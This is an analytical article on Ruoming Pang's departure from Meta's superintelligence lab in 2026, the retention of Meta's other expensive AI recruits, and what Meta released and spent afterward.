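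Other people's choices don't settle why Pang left. Several costly recruits left MSL within a year or so, which could point to a shared problem, but rival companies were also losing people quickly. Luke Metz left OpenAI for MSL, his third leading AI company in eight months, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. So at least one experienced researcher who knew OpenAI well was willing to work for the manager LeCun had criticised.

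Pang's pay package did not keep him at Meta, and the reason he left is not public. The only reported evidence of his mood is his own statement that he was happy. He may still have been unhappy, since people often hide that from their colleagues, but anyone who claims he was fleeing must assume he didn't mean what he said.

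## Did Meta keep its other highly paid researchers?

Meta seems to have kept most of them for at least a year. Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025 named eleven recruits, and by September 2026 only Jiahui Yu was known to have left. Pang, Matt Deitke and Andrew Tulloch bring the total to fourteen, of whom at least three (Pang, Yu and Tulloch) have left.

### Fourteen recruits and what happened to them

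The eleven came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Fortune (2025), although the memo also linked Johan Schalkwyk to the voice start-up Sesame. Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren all signed with Meta on 27 June, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune. An empty cell in the table means nothing reliable is known.

| Recruit | Came from | Reported pay | Joined | Left | Destination |
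|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | | by 30 June 2025 | | |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | | 27 June 2025 | | |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | | by 30 June 2025 | | |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | | by 30 June 2025 | | |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | | by 30 June 2025 | | |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | | by 30 June 2025 | | |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | | 27 June 2025 | | |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, earlier Google | | by 30 June 2025 | | |
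| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | | by 30 June 2025 | | |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | $100 million (a guess) | 27 June 2025 | August 2026 | His own start-up |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | | 27 June 2025 | | |
| Ruoming Pang | Apple | More than $200 million over several years | July 2025 | February 2026 | OpenAI |
| Matt Deitke | Vercept | $250 million over four years | by August 2025 | | |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab | Undisclosed, after he refused a larger reported offer | October 2025 | September 2026 | Reportedly Anthropic |

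The pay column is mostly empty, so "highly paid" is partly an assumption. Yu's figure, about 700 million yuan, comes from a headline in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The outlet says Meta gave a few leaders packages worth $100 million and infers that Yu was probably senior enough to be one of them, but that isn't evidence of what Meta paid him.

At most eleven of the fourteen were still at Meta on 10 September 2026, the day after Tulloch told colleagues he was going. The number could be lower, because researchers can leave without posting about it or being reported on. There is no recent evidence either way for most of the eleven, though Tech Buzz China's researcher profile *REN Hongyu (任泓宇)* (2026) listed Ren at Meta on 10 June 2026. Such profiles can be out of date. Tulloch's own website still placed him at Meta after the news of his exit.

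The eleven people named in the memo are the fairest group to judge Meta by, because Zuckerberg chose them before anyone could know who would stay. Pang is on the longer list partly because he left, so using that list makes Meta's record look worse. Some coverage mixes up the two groups, such as 智东西, which mentions the eleven and then immediately names Yu and Pang as having left. Pang wasn't in the memo, which came out a week before news of his hire.

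Most of Meta's wider group of AI recruits also appear to have stayed. Meta had recruited more than 50 AI researchers, engineers and other staff by the time it hired Tulloch, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by TipRanks. The five known exits (Pang, Yu, Tulloch and two recruits who left in August 2025) are at most about a tenth of that group, though unreported exits would raise the share.

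### One, three or eight exits in August 2025

The two researchers who left early, Ethan Knight and Avi Verma, each returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) credits WIRED with the story. Another researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, announced the same week that he was leaving too, writing that he had felt "the pull to take on a different kind of risk".

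News outlets then published different totals. WIRED counted at least three resignations from the new lab, and Business Insider counted at least eight from MSL. Particle.news' *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Faces Early Churn as New Hires Return to OpenAI* gives both figures. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold told The Verge that only Knight had left TBD Lab.

All three counts can be right, because they cover different groups. Arnold counted people who had worked in TBD Lab. Field noted that Verma and Agarwal reportedly never started there, and Arnold placed them in the wider organisation. Business Insider counted anyone who left MSL. According to TipRanks, most of its eight were longtime employees who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure. One was Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI work at Meta for years and was also going to OpenAI.

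The Decoder wrote that Meta's distinction "seems like PR hair-splitting". That's fair when judging whether people wanted to work at MSL, since researchers who quit before joining the top team still left MSL. But the distinction matters for judging the expensive packages, because many of the best-paid recruits were in TBD Lab. Arnold's count is too narrow even for that purpose. Meta had just hired Verma from OpenAI, so his departure was a failed recruitment whichever team he was meant to join.

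The best count of departures among that summer's recruits is probably two, Knight and Verma. Agarwal is a borderline case because he joined Meta in April 2025, before MSL existed, and moved to the superintelligence team later. Nayak and the other longtime staff also left, but their departures don't show whether a nine-figure offer can keep a newcomer.

Eight exits in just under two months is also few for an organisation of about 3,000 people. That is less than 0.3% of the staff, and Meta surely had other departures that went unreported. Its spokesperson said some attrition was normal for an organisation of that size. The eight exits got attention because they came so soon after the hiring spree, and because Meta had paused most hiring at MSL while it planned its 2026 budget.

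Three researchers left Meta in August 2025, but only two of them had joined during the summer campaign, and the reports of their exits don't mention a $200 million package for any of them. These exits may be the origin of an unsupported claim that three hires on $200 million packages left Meta before Pang. Pang is the first person with a reported package of that size whose exit became public.

Knight and Verma's reasons are not public. They may have had too little time to decide. Outlook Business reported that Zuckerberg courted recruits at his Lake Tahoe estate and made "exploding offers" that expired within days. Such an offer stops a candidate from collecting rival bids, but it also leads some people to accept before they are sure. A recruit who regrets the choice loses little besides future pay by leaving in the first month, especially if the former employer will restore their job and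 stock. It is not known whether OpenAI did so for Knight and Verma.

### How Meta kept Shengjia Zhao

Meta nearly lost one of the eleven within weeks. Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI and signed paperwork to do so, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Meta responded by giving him the title of chief AI scientist.

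Zuckerberg announced the appointment on 25 July 2025. He wrote that Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction for our new lab", as quoted in Reuters' *Meta names ChatGPT co-creator as chief scientist of Superintelligence Lab* (2025). Meta already had a chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone instead said Zhao had co-founded MSL and been its scientific leader from the start, which would make the title a formality. Both accounts could be true, since Zhao could have led the science informally, grown frustrated that nobody had said so, and stayed once Zuckerberg acknowledged his role.

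If the Financial Times is right, money alone was not enough to keep Zhao even in his first month, when his pay was still to come. A title and direct access to Zuckerberg may have persuaded him to stay. These cost Meta almost nothing in cash, but a company can give only one person control of the research agenda. When Pang arrived at Meta, Wang already led the division, and within three weeks Zhao was setting its scientific direction.

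### Jiahui Yu's exit after thirteen months

Yu announced in mid-August 2026 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. He said it would work on a problem he considered vital to humanity's future, but he did not name the problem.

He had been one of the most important people in the lab. According to 智东西, he set up TBD Lab with Zuckerberg and Wang and led its work on multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. His team contributed to Muse Spark and its voice mode. It also built the image and video generators Muse Image and Muse Video, which came out in early July 2026. In his farewell post, he said he was proud of those projects and even prouder of the team. Several Meta colleagues replied to wish him well.

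Yu's history makes his exit less surprising. He worked at Google DeepMind from 2022 to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, so his thirteen months at Meta were only a little shorter than his usual stay. Many of the people Meta could recruit that summer had similar histories, since a company that hires from its rivals gets people who are willing to move.

Yu probably gave up a lot of money. If he had the same terms as the hypothetical researcher with a $200 million package and quarterly vesting, he would have kept $45 million in stock and lost $135 million by leaving after thirteen months. A rival laboratory could have replaced the loss with a make-whole award, but as a founder he has no new employer to do that. He might still come out ahead if investors value his company highly, and AI researchers with his record can raise large sums, but he would be exchanging shares in a listed company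 for shares in a new startup.

### Tulloch's exit after eleven months

Tulloch was the best-known recruit because of the offer he had turned down in 2025. He joined Meta that October for an undisclosed sum. He had worked there for eleven years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023, so he knew the company far better than most of the newcomers did.

Andrew Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving Meta. The day before, the company had launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, shop online and do other tasks with a user's permission. Albergotti (2026) broke the news in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reporting that Tulloch had put off his departure until the launch. 凤凰网, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Tulloch had not told colleagues where he was going.

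A day later the Journal reported that Tulloch was joining Anthropic, citing people familiar with the situation. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* noted that neither company had confirmed the move. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) added that he would work on performance and inference, making models cheaper to train and faster to run. That would suit his background, but InternetUA took the story from another website and doesn't explain how anyone knew what he would work on.

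Tulloch's departure is well supported. The reports of where he went are plausible but rely on anonymous sources. Albergotti said it was unclear exactly why he left, and TNW knew of no outlet that had reported a reason.

It's also hard to infer Tulloch's motives from his choice of Anthropic. Researchers sometimes go there for its emphasis on safety, but TNW had reported in August that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry. He may have wanted the mission, the money, the particular job, or some mixture.

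Tulloch's timing is odd if his contract had the usual twelve-month vesting cliff. With such a cliff, the hypothetical researcher could collect $45 million in stock by staying one more month, which few people would give up. Perhaps Tulloch's stock vested sooner, or Anthropic agreed to cover the loss. He may also have stayed on the payroll into October, since the reports give the day he told colleagues he was leaving, not his last day.

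### Do people leave once the first year's pay is secure?

These exits raise the cynical but reasonable suspicion that recruits stay just long enough to collect the first year's money. Some of Meta's offers reportedly put much of the pay in the first year, and studies of ordinary employees found that resignations rise soon after stock vests.

Yu fits this reading best, because he left about seven weeks after his first anniversary. Tulloch announced his exit a month before his first anniversary, so he fits only if he stayed long enough to complete the year. Pang left after seven months, so he fits only if his first year's stock vested when he joined or soon after. Knight and Verma don't fit, because they left before they could have earned much, and a repayment clause might have made them return any signing bonus.

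| Who left | Time at Meta | Had the first year passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Verma | Less than a month | No |
| Pang | About seven months | No |
| Tulloch | About eleven months | Not when he told colleagues |
| Yu | About thirteen months | Yes |

The people who stayed are stronger evidence against the theory. All eleven of the memo's recruits had been at Meta for a year by the end of June 2026, assuming that none had left unnoticed. If the first year's money had kept them there, several should have resigned that summer, but by mid-September only Yu's exit had become public.

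It is also unclear why someone who cares mainly about money would leave after one year, when the hypothetical researcher still has three quarters of her stock to come. A front-loaded package makes the theory more plausible, but even if Deitke received $100 million in his first year, he would still be due $50 million a year, and a rival would have to nearly match that.

A narrower version of the theory ties the departures to quarterly vesting dates. Meta's published awards to executives vest around the middle of February, May, August and November. If the researchers' stock follows the same calendar, Pang left within days of one vesting date, and Yu made his announcement a day or two before another. Tulloch's announcement came about three and a half weeks later. The timing could be coincidence, because vesting dates come every three months and any departure falls within about seven weeks of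 one.

Yu and Tulloch also both left soon after a product launch, and Tulloch reportedly waited for his. He may have wanted to finish the work or leave on good terms. Part of his pay may also have depended on the launch. Pang, however, left about two months before MSL released its first model.

Even a perfect match in one or two cases would prove little. In the study by Jochem and colleagues, chief executives' resignation rate was 5% normally and 21.2% after early vesting. If each of Meta's eleven recruits independently had a 5% chance of leaving during the period, exactly one would leave about 33% of the time. With a 21.2% chance, that would happen about 22% of the time. One exit would be unsurprising at either rate, although the second is more than four times the first.

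The recruits' decisions are probably not independent either. Many of the recruits had worked together before, so if one leaves for a start-up, others may follow. This further weakens the evidence from eleven people, who behave more like three or four groups than eleven separate cases. Settling the question would require the vesting dates and last working days of a few dozen recruits, which only Meta has.

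### Did other laboratories do better?

Other companies also lost prominent researchers. The next table lists exits in August and early September 2026 that TNW and 凤凰网 reported. Yu and Tulloch announced theirs in the same weeks.

| Laboratory | Who left | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, and three other senior researchers | Their own start-up |
| OpenAI | Barret Zoph | Google |
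| OpenAI | Luke Metz | Meta |
| Meta | Jiahui Yu | His own start-up |
| Meta | Andrew Tulloch | Reportedly Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Jacob Coxon | Resigned over the risks of AI |

The table is a poor guide to which company keeps its staff, although by this count Google had the worst few weeks and Anthropic the best. It leaves out everyone who isn't famous. It also doesn't account for company size, and four people are a tiny fraction of Google's AI researchers. Finally, it doesn't distinguish between people who left for better pay and people who would have left regardless of pay. Coxon resigned because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives, so a larger stock grant from Anthropic would probably not have changed his mind.

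Thinking Machines Lab may have had more trouble keeping people than any other lab. Its co-founders Tulloch, Zoph and Metz had all left before they changed jobs again in August and September. TNW reported that Meta also hired five of the lab's founding members in the spring of 2026, after Mira Murati, its chief executive, refused to sell Meta the whole company. Founders usually own a far larger share of their start-up than an employee owns of Meta, so a large stake in a promising company evidently doesn't reliably keep people either.

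The count of about 630 former Meta employees at OpenAI partly reflects Meta's size, and it excludes anyone who left for a start-up, as Yu did, or for another lab.

A retention rate avoids some of these problems because it compares the people who left with the people who could have, but the result depends heavily on how it is calculated. For example, two laboratories might each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 20 of them. One replaces each leaver as they go and stays at 100. The other hires quickly and ends the year with 300, or about 200 on average. Annual turnover, measured against average staff, is 20% at the first and 10% at the second, even though both kept 80 of their original 100 people. MSL and its rivals were all growing, so a low turnover rate could mean that most of the staff had just arrived.

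Layoffs further complicate the comparison. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, and a retention rate that counts every exit would treat those people as having chosen to leave. A rate that counts only resignations would exclude them, but it would not separate out people who resigned because they expected to lose their jobs. Either rate would also combine a few dozen recruits on enormous packages with thousands of ordinary employees, so it would not show how many of those recruits stayed.

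Pay differences alone don't explain much. According to WIRED's 2025 figures, repeated by 智东西, AI engineers earned $186,000 to $3.2 million a year at Meta and $212,000 to $2.5 million at OpenAI, but these ranges don't show what most of them earned. Meta lost Pang to OpenAI and then, Fried reported, hired Metz from OpenAI ten days after the news of Yu's exit.

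## What did the exit mean for Meta's AI strategy?

Meta's AI releases had no visible setback after Pang left. MSL released its first model about seven weeks later and what Meta calls its first frontier model in October 2026. But Pang's work may have contributed to these releases, and nobody can know what Meta would have released if he had stayed.

### What observers expected in February 2026

Observer called the departure "another setback" for Zuckerberg's elite team and wrote that it complicated his ambition to dominate the race to superintelligence. It listed other losses, including Bert Maher, a software engineer who joined Anthropic after 12 years at Meta. Business Today wrote more cautiously that losing such a prominent recruit so soon after an expensive hiring campaign "could complicate" Meta's plans. If the two publications were right, Meta's next models should have been late or disappointing.

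Ada (2026) argued in *Meta*, a column for the Chinese outlet TechFlow, that Meta could buy computing power worth hundreds of billions but could not retain key people. If so, we would expect more of the expensive recruits to have left after Pang.

Fortune (2025) published a broader version of this argument seven months before Pang left. Its examples were Michael Ovitz, whose brief time at Disney cost the company $140 million, and Henrique de Castro, who lasted little more than a year at Yahoo after it hired him from Google for about $60 million. Neither is a good precedent for Pang, because the commentary presents both men as failures in their new jobs, while Pang left after a rival had pursued him for months.

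None of these writers called the exit ordinary turnover. Observer came closest by also describing the move as the latest sign of an intensifying talent war. Fried made the point more directly in August, describing Luke Metz as the latest leading researcher to move between several rival labs. If moves like these are normal, Meta should have lost some people and hired others, with little effect on its models.

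All of these predictions are vague. Almost any outcome would fit "could complicate", and nobody said how late or how weak Meta's models would be.

### What Meta released after Pang left

| Date in 2026 | Release | Time since Pang left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark, MSL's first large language model | About seven weeks |
| Early July | Muse Image and Muse Video, which generate pictures and video | Over four months |
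| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a small model that anyone can download | Almost six months |
| 8 September | Muse, a personal AI agent | Almost seven months |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, a larger language model | Almost eight months |

Muse Spark was a clear recovery from Llama 4. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, ranked it among the top five models in April.

Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which Meta published for others to run and modify. It is small enough to run on a personal computer, so it is weak evidence of how well Meta can train models on its largest clusters.

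The Muse agent became the most-downloaded free app on Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI刹车，Meta狂飙*, a column from 30 September, noted that it had taken the top spot in the American store from ChatGPT. Zuckerberg claimed it had millions of users after two weeks.

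These figures are impressive for a new app, but they measure curiosity better than lasting use. Meta also made Muse very cheap to try, giving users up to 100 million free tokens a week, according to the technology newsletter Sources. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The 2.5 million downloads are also tiny compared with the 3.64 billion people who used Meta's apps on an average day in September.

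The Muse Wonder release matters most for Meta's standing. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". In the first-quarter results, published in April, he had described Muse Spark only as the lab's first model (Meta, 2026). So Meta apparently did not think a top-five ranking had put it at the frontier.

"Frontier" is also Meta's own label. According to a VentureBeat headline that Witman links to, Muse Wonder comes in two versions, and outside developers can use only the weaker one through Meta's API. That makes the stronger version harder for outsiders to test.

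Meta had caught up a good deal by December 2026, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still had the strongest public models. The size of the remaining gap is harder to judge, because Muse Spark's ranking came six months before Muse Wonder and a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are.

### Which prediction did best?

There is little sign of the setback that Observer expected. Zuckerberg's founding memo set a goal of about a year, and Muse Wonder came out a little over 15 months after the memo, so it was roughly on time if Meta's label is fair. Even if it was a few months late, large models are often delayed for reasons unrelated to any one person.

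Ada's prediction was slightly more accurate. Yu and Tulloch both left by September, but most of the publicly named recruits seem to have stayed for at least a year, so the money evidently kept some people but not all.

Ordinary turnover fits the record best. Meta lost researchers and hired Metz, and its rivals also lost staff. TMTPost reported that three OpenAI executives announced their departures on the same day in late September. But turnover was also the easiest explanation to confirm, since it required only that nothing dramatic happen.

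### Why the releases can't show that the exit did no harm

Muse Spark is a poor test of how Meta managed without Pang, because most of the work on it must have happened while he was there. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, translated in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang said that a frontier model takes many months. The lab has to build the technical systems, prepare the data, pre-train the model and then post-train it, which needs further systems.

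Pang left seven weeks before Meta released Muse Spark. By then Meta must already have had the training systems, and it had probably finished most of the pre-training. Outlook Business reported that Pang told colleagues the infrastructure was in good shape. If he was right, Muse Spark may be partly his achievement.

Muse Wonder is a better but still imperfect test. It came out almost eight months after Pang left, so other people must have overseen much of its training. They may still have used systems he designed or improved, because good training software stays useful for years, as AXLearn did at Apple.

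For the same reason, any damage could take a long time to appear. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta was building a five-gigawatt training cluster, according to 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse*. Software that works well on today's clusters may need major changes on one that size, and Meta might miss Pang more then than it did in April.

The bigger difficulty is that no one can observe how Meta would have done if Pang had stayed. If Muse Wonder would have come out in July with him there, his exit delayed it by three months, but outsiders would have seen only an October release. Whoever took over may also have done the job better and released the model a month earlier than Pang would have.

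The effect of Pang's exit on Meta's AI strategy is hard to isolate because it was a single departure from one company, in a year when Meta also changed its spending, its organisation and much of its staff. Jochem and colleagues, by contrast, could compare hundreds of companies in their study of early vesting.

Meta has not publicly named a successor to Pang. The heads of MSL Infra and Meta Compute, or their deputies, may have divided his work between them. If he worked inside TBD Lab, as the unofficial organisation chart shows, someone there may have taken over instead.

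### How Zuckerberg and Wang explain the recovery

On the day Muse Wonder came out, Zuckerberg and Wang gave their own account to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. His podcast published the conversation and a partial transcript (Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*).

In April 2025, shortly after the poor reception of Llama 4, Zuckerberg messaged Wang to ask for a call, which lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first two principles were that Meta needed only a small number of very good people and that it should be willing to start from scratch. According to Witman, Zuckerberg told Collison he was unhappy with the direction of Llama 4 and ready to rebuild the team.

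He had been more critical of himself in an interview on 25 September. He called the period after Llama 4 the scariest moment, because he had thought Meta was on track and it wasn't. He had set up the language-model team like the ones that run Instagram's recommendations or Meta's advertising, with hundreds or even a thousand people working in parallel. He now believes training a language model takes a small group working closely together.

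Wang told Senra that fewer than 200 people built the Muse agent. Huxiu's summary also mentions more than 200 researchers reporting directly to Wang, which doesn't quite match, but either figure is small for a division of about 3,000. The team had a prototype within one or two weeks in February 2026, the month Pang left, and spent the next seven months making it reliable. They listed more than 100 things the agent should be able to do, then tested and trained it on each.

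Meta had to commit the money before it knew whether its AI strategy would work. Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to spend "$100 billion, $200 billion", even though "we haven't seen the models yet". He asked Wang whether he was sure. Susan Li, the finance chief, took Wang aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii. Wang recalled her warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

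Witman points out that the $100 billion was an offhand figure, but it roughly matches Meta's spending in 2026. Pang was still at Meta when the company committed to that spending, though OpenAI was probably already pursuing him.

The two people with the most to gain from this success story told it on the day of a product launch. If Muse Wonder had failed, the same decisions would look reckless. The parts about Llama 4 are more credible because in them Zuckerberg was admitting his own mistakes.

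If a few exceptional people matter more than a large staff, as their theory holds, then losing one of them, such as Pang, should hurt more. Wang compared research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds bring most of the value, and contrasted it with building a skyscraper, where progress is steady and predictable. A lab doing the first kind of work can withstand losing some researchers, because nobody knows in advance who will make a valuable find. Training infrastructure seems closer to the skyscraper, since everyone in the lab depends on it every day. But systematic engineering is easier to document and hand over than a researcher's intuition.

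### How large was $200 million for Meta?

Pang's package was very small for Meta, though enormous for one person. The next table uses a figure of about $50 million a year, assuming the package ran for four years. The 2025 figures come from the annual results Meta (2026) published in January, and the half-year figure comes from its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). The 2026 forecast is Meta's from October, as reported in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

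| Meta's spending | Amount | Pang's pay for the same period, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2025 | $72.2 billion | 0.07% |
| Capital spending, 2026 (forecast) | $135 billion to $145 billion | About 0.04% |
| Stock pay for all staff, 2025 | $20.4 billion | 0.24% |
| Stock pay for all staff, first half of 2026 | $13.7 billion | 0.18% |

The midpoint of Meta's 2026 spending forecast for data centres and equipment is $140 billion, or $50 million about every three hours. In January, Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. The midpoint has since risen by $15 billion, 75 times Pang's entire package.

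Meta didn't lose $200 million when he left, either, because he would normally have forfeited any stock that had not vested.

Together, the pay packages are a more serious expense. Meta's stock pay rose by $4.7 billion, or 52%, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. In October 2025, Meta had warned investors that it expected employee compensation to be the second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure, and specifically mentioned AI talent, according to Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). Its shares fell in after-hours trading that day.

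The $4.7 billion covers everyone at Meta, so it doesn't measure what the AI recruits cost. Meta had recruited more than 50 people by October 2025. Even if each earned $50 million a year, their pay would total about $2.5 billion, or a little under 2% of capital spending. Most probably earned far less.

### Is such pay cheap beside the computing it directs?

The argument for paying so much is that even a slight gain in the productivity of Meta's chips could be worth more than any salary. Pang would have had to make Meta's $140 billion of capital spending only 0.04% more productive for the company to recover $50 million a year. But this calculation overstates the case for his pay in two ways.

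Data centres and chips last for several years, so a single year's purchases overstate the cost of the computing Meta uses in that year. Depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its useful life, is a better measure. Meta recorded $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation in the first half of 2026, or about $25 billion a year. Pang would have to save 0.2% of that annual amount to cover his pay.

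Moreover, Meta uses much of the equipment to rank posts, choose advertisements and run finished models for users, not to train large models. The share used for training is not public. If it is a tenth, training equipment costs about $2.5 billion a year, and Pang would have to make it 2% more productive to cover his pay.

| Cost of the computing he could improve | Saving needed to cover $50 million |
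|---|---|
| $140 billion (all capital spending in 2026) | 0.04% |
| $25 billion (a year's depreciation) | 0.2% |
| $2.5 billion (a tenth of the depreciation) | 2% |

Someone who runs training systems could still plausibly save 2%. The true threshold may be lower, because the table leaves out electricity and staff, and because depreciation will rise as Meta starts using the equipment it is buying now. Releasing a model a month earlier may also be worth more than the chips saved.

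But whether Pang was worth his pay depends on how much better he was than the person Meta would otherwise have put in the job. If a colleague on $5 million a year could have achieved most of the same savings, Pang's extra $45 million bought only the difference between their results. Nobody outside Meta can estimate that difference, and it may be hard to estimate inside Meta too.

The argument also fails when it is applied to all 50 of Meta's recruits together. Meta could justify each recruit's pay by assuming that he or she makes the whole computing budget 2% more productive, but together they would then have to make it 100% more productive. Researchers who work on the same model produce its gains jointly, so a company that pays each of them as if the gain were theirs alone will overpay.

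Finally, if the data centres turn out to be a bad investment, running them efficiently will not rescue it. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after it pays for equipment, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier. About 98% of its revenue that quarter still came from advertising. Investors seemed content for the moment. The shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October, which Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes to strong revenue growth and the early popularity of the new AI tools.

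### Costs that don't appear in the package

Very large packages may also upset other employees. If Pang's package ran for four years, he earned roughly 130 times as much as the median Meta employee. In May 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, with severance costing $1.18 billion, or about $150,000 per person. People who lost their jobs or saw their teams shrink could reasonably resent the sums Meta was offering newcomers.

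There is little direct evidence of how much damage this did. Several longtime engineers left in the months after the hiring campaign, and Maher went to Anthropic, but their reasons are mostly unknown. They may have resented the newcomers' pay or realized that they too could earn more elsewhere.

Higher pay across the industry is easier to document. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reported that OpenAI improved its pay after losing staff to Meta. This makes Meta's recruits harder to keep, since a rival that pays its existing staff more can also offer more to someone like Pang. Meta's campaign may have indirectly raised OpenAI's offer to him.

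Higher pay for ordinary employees could cost Meta far more than the star packages. Meta's stock pay ran at about $27 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If competition forces the company to raise this by 10%, the extra $2.7 billion a year would pay for 54 people on Pang's terms. Meta seems to expect to keep paying people largely in stock. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly for employee pay, which would let it issue more stock without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

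Meta also loses knowledge when a leader goes, even though the software, its documentation and most of the team remain. The leader may be the only one who remembers why the team rejected a certain design, which faults tend to occur together, or whom to call when a training run stalls at night. Successors can relearn most of this, but they will learn some of it through expensive failures. The loss was limited in Pang's case, because he spent only seven months at Meta and had learned much of what he knew at Google and Apple.

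OpenAI may benefit from what Pang learned at Meta about running very large clusters, even if he shares nothing confidential. His move could therefore hurt Meta more than his retirement would have.
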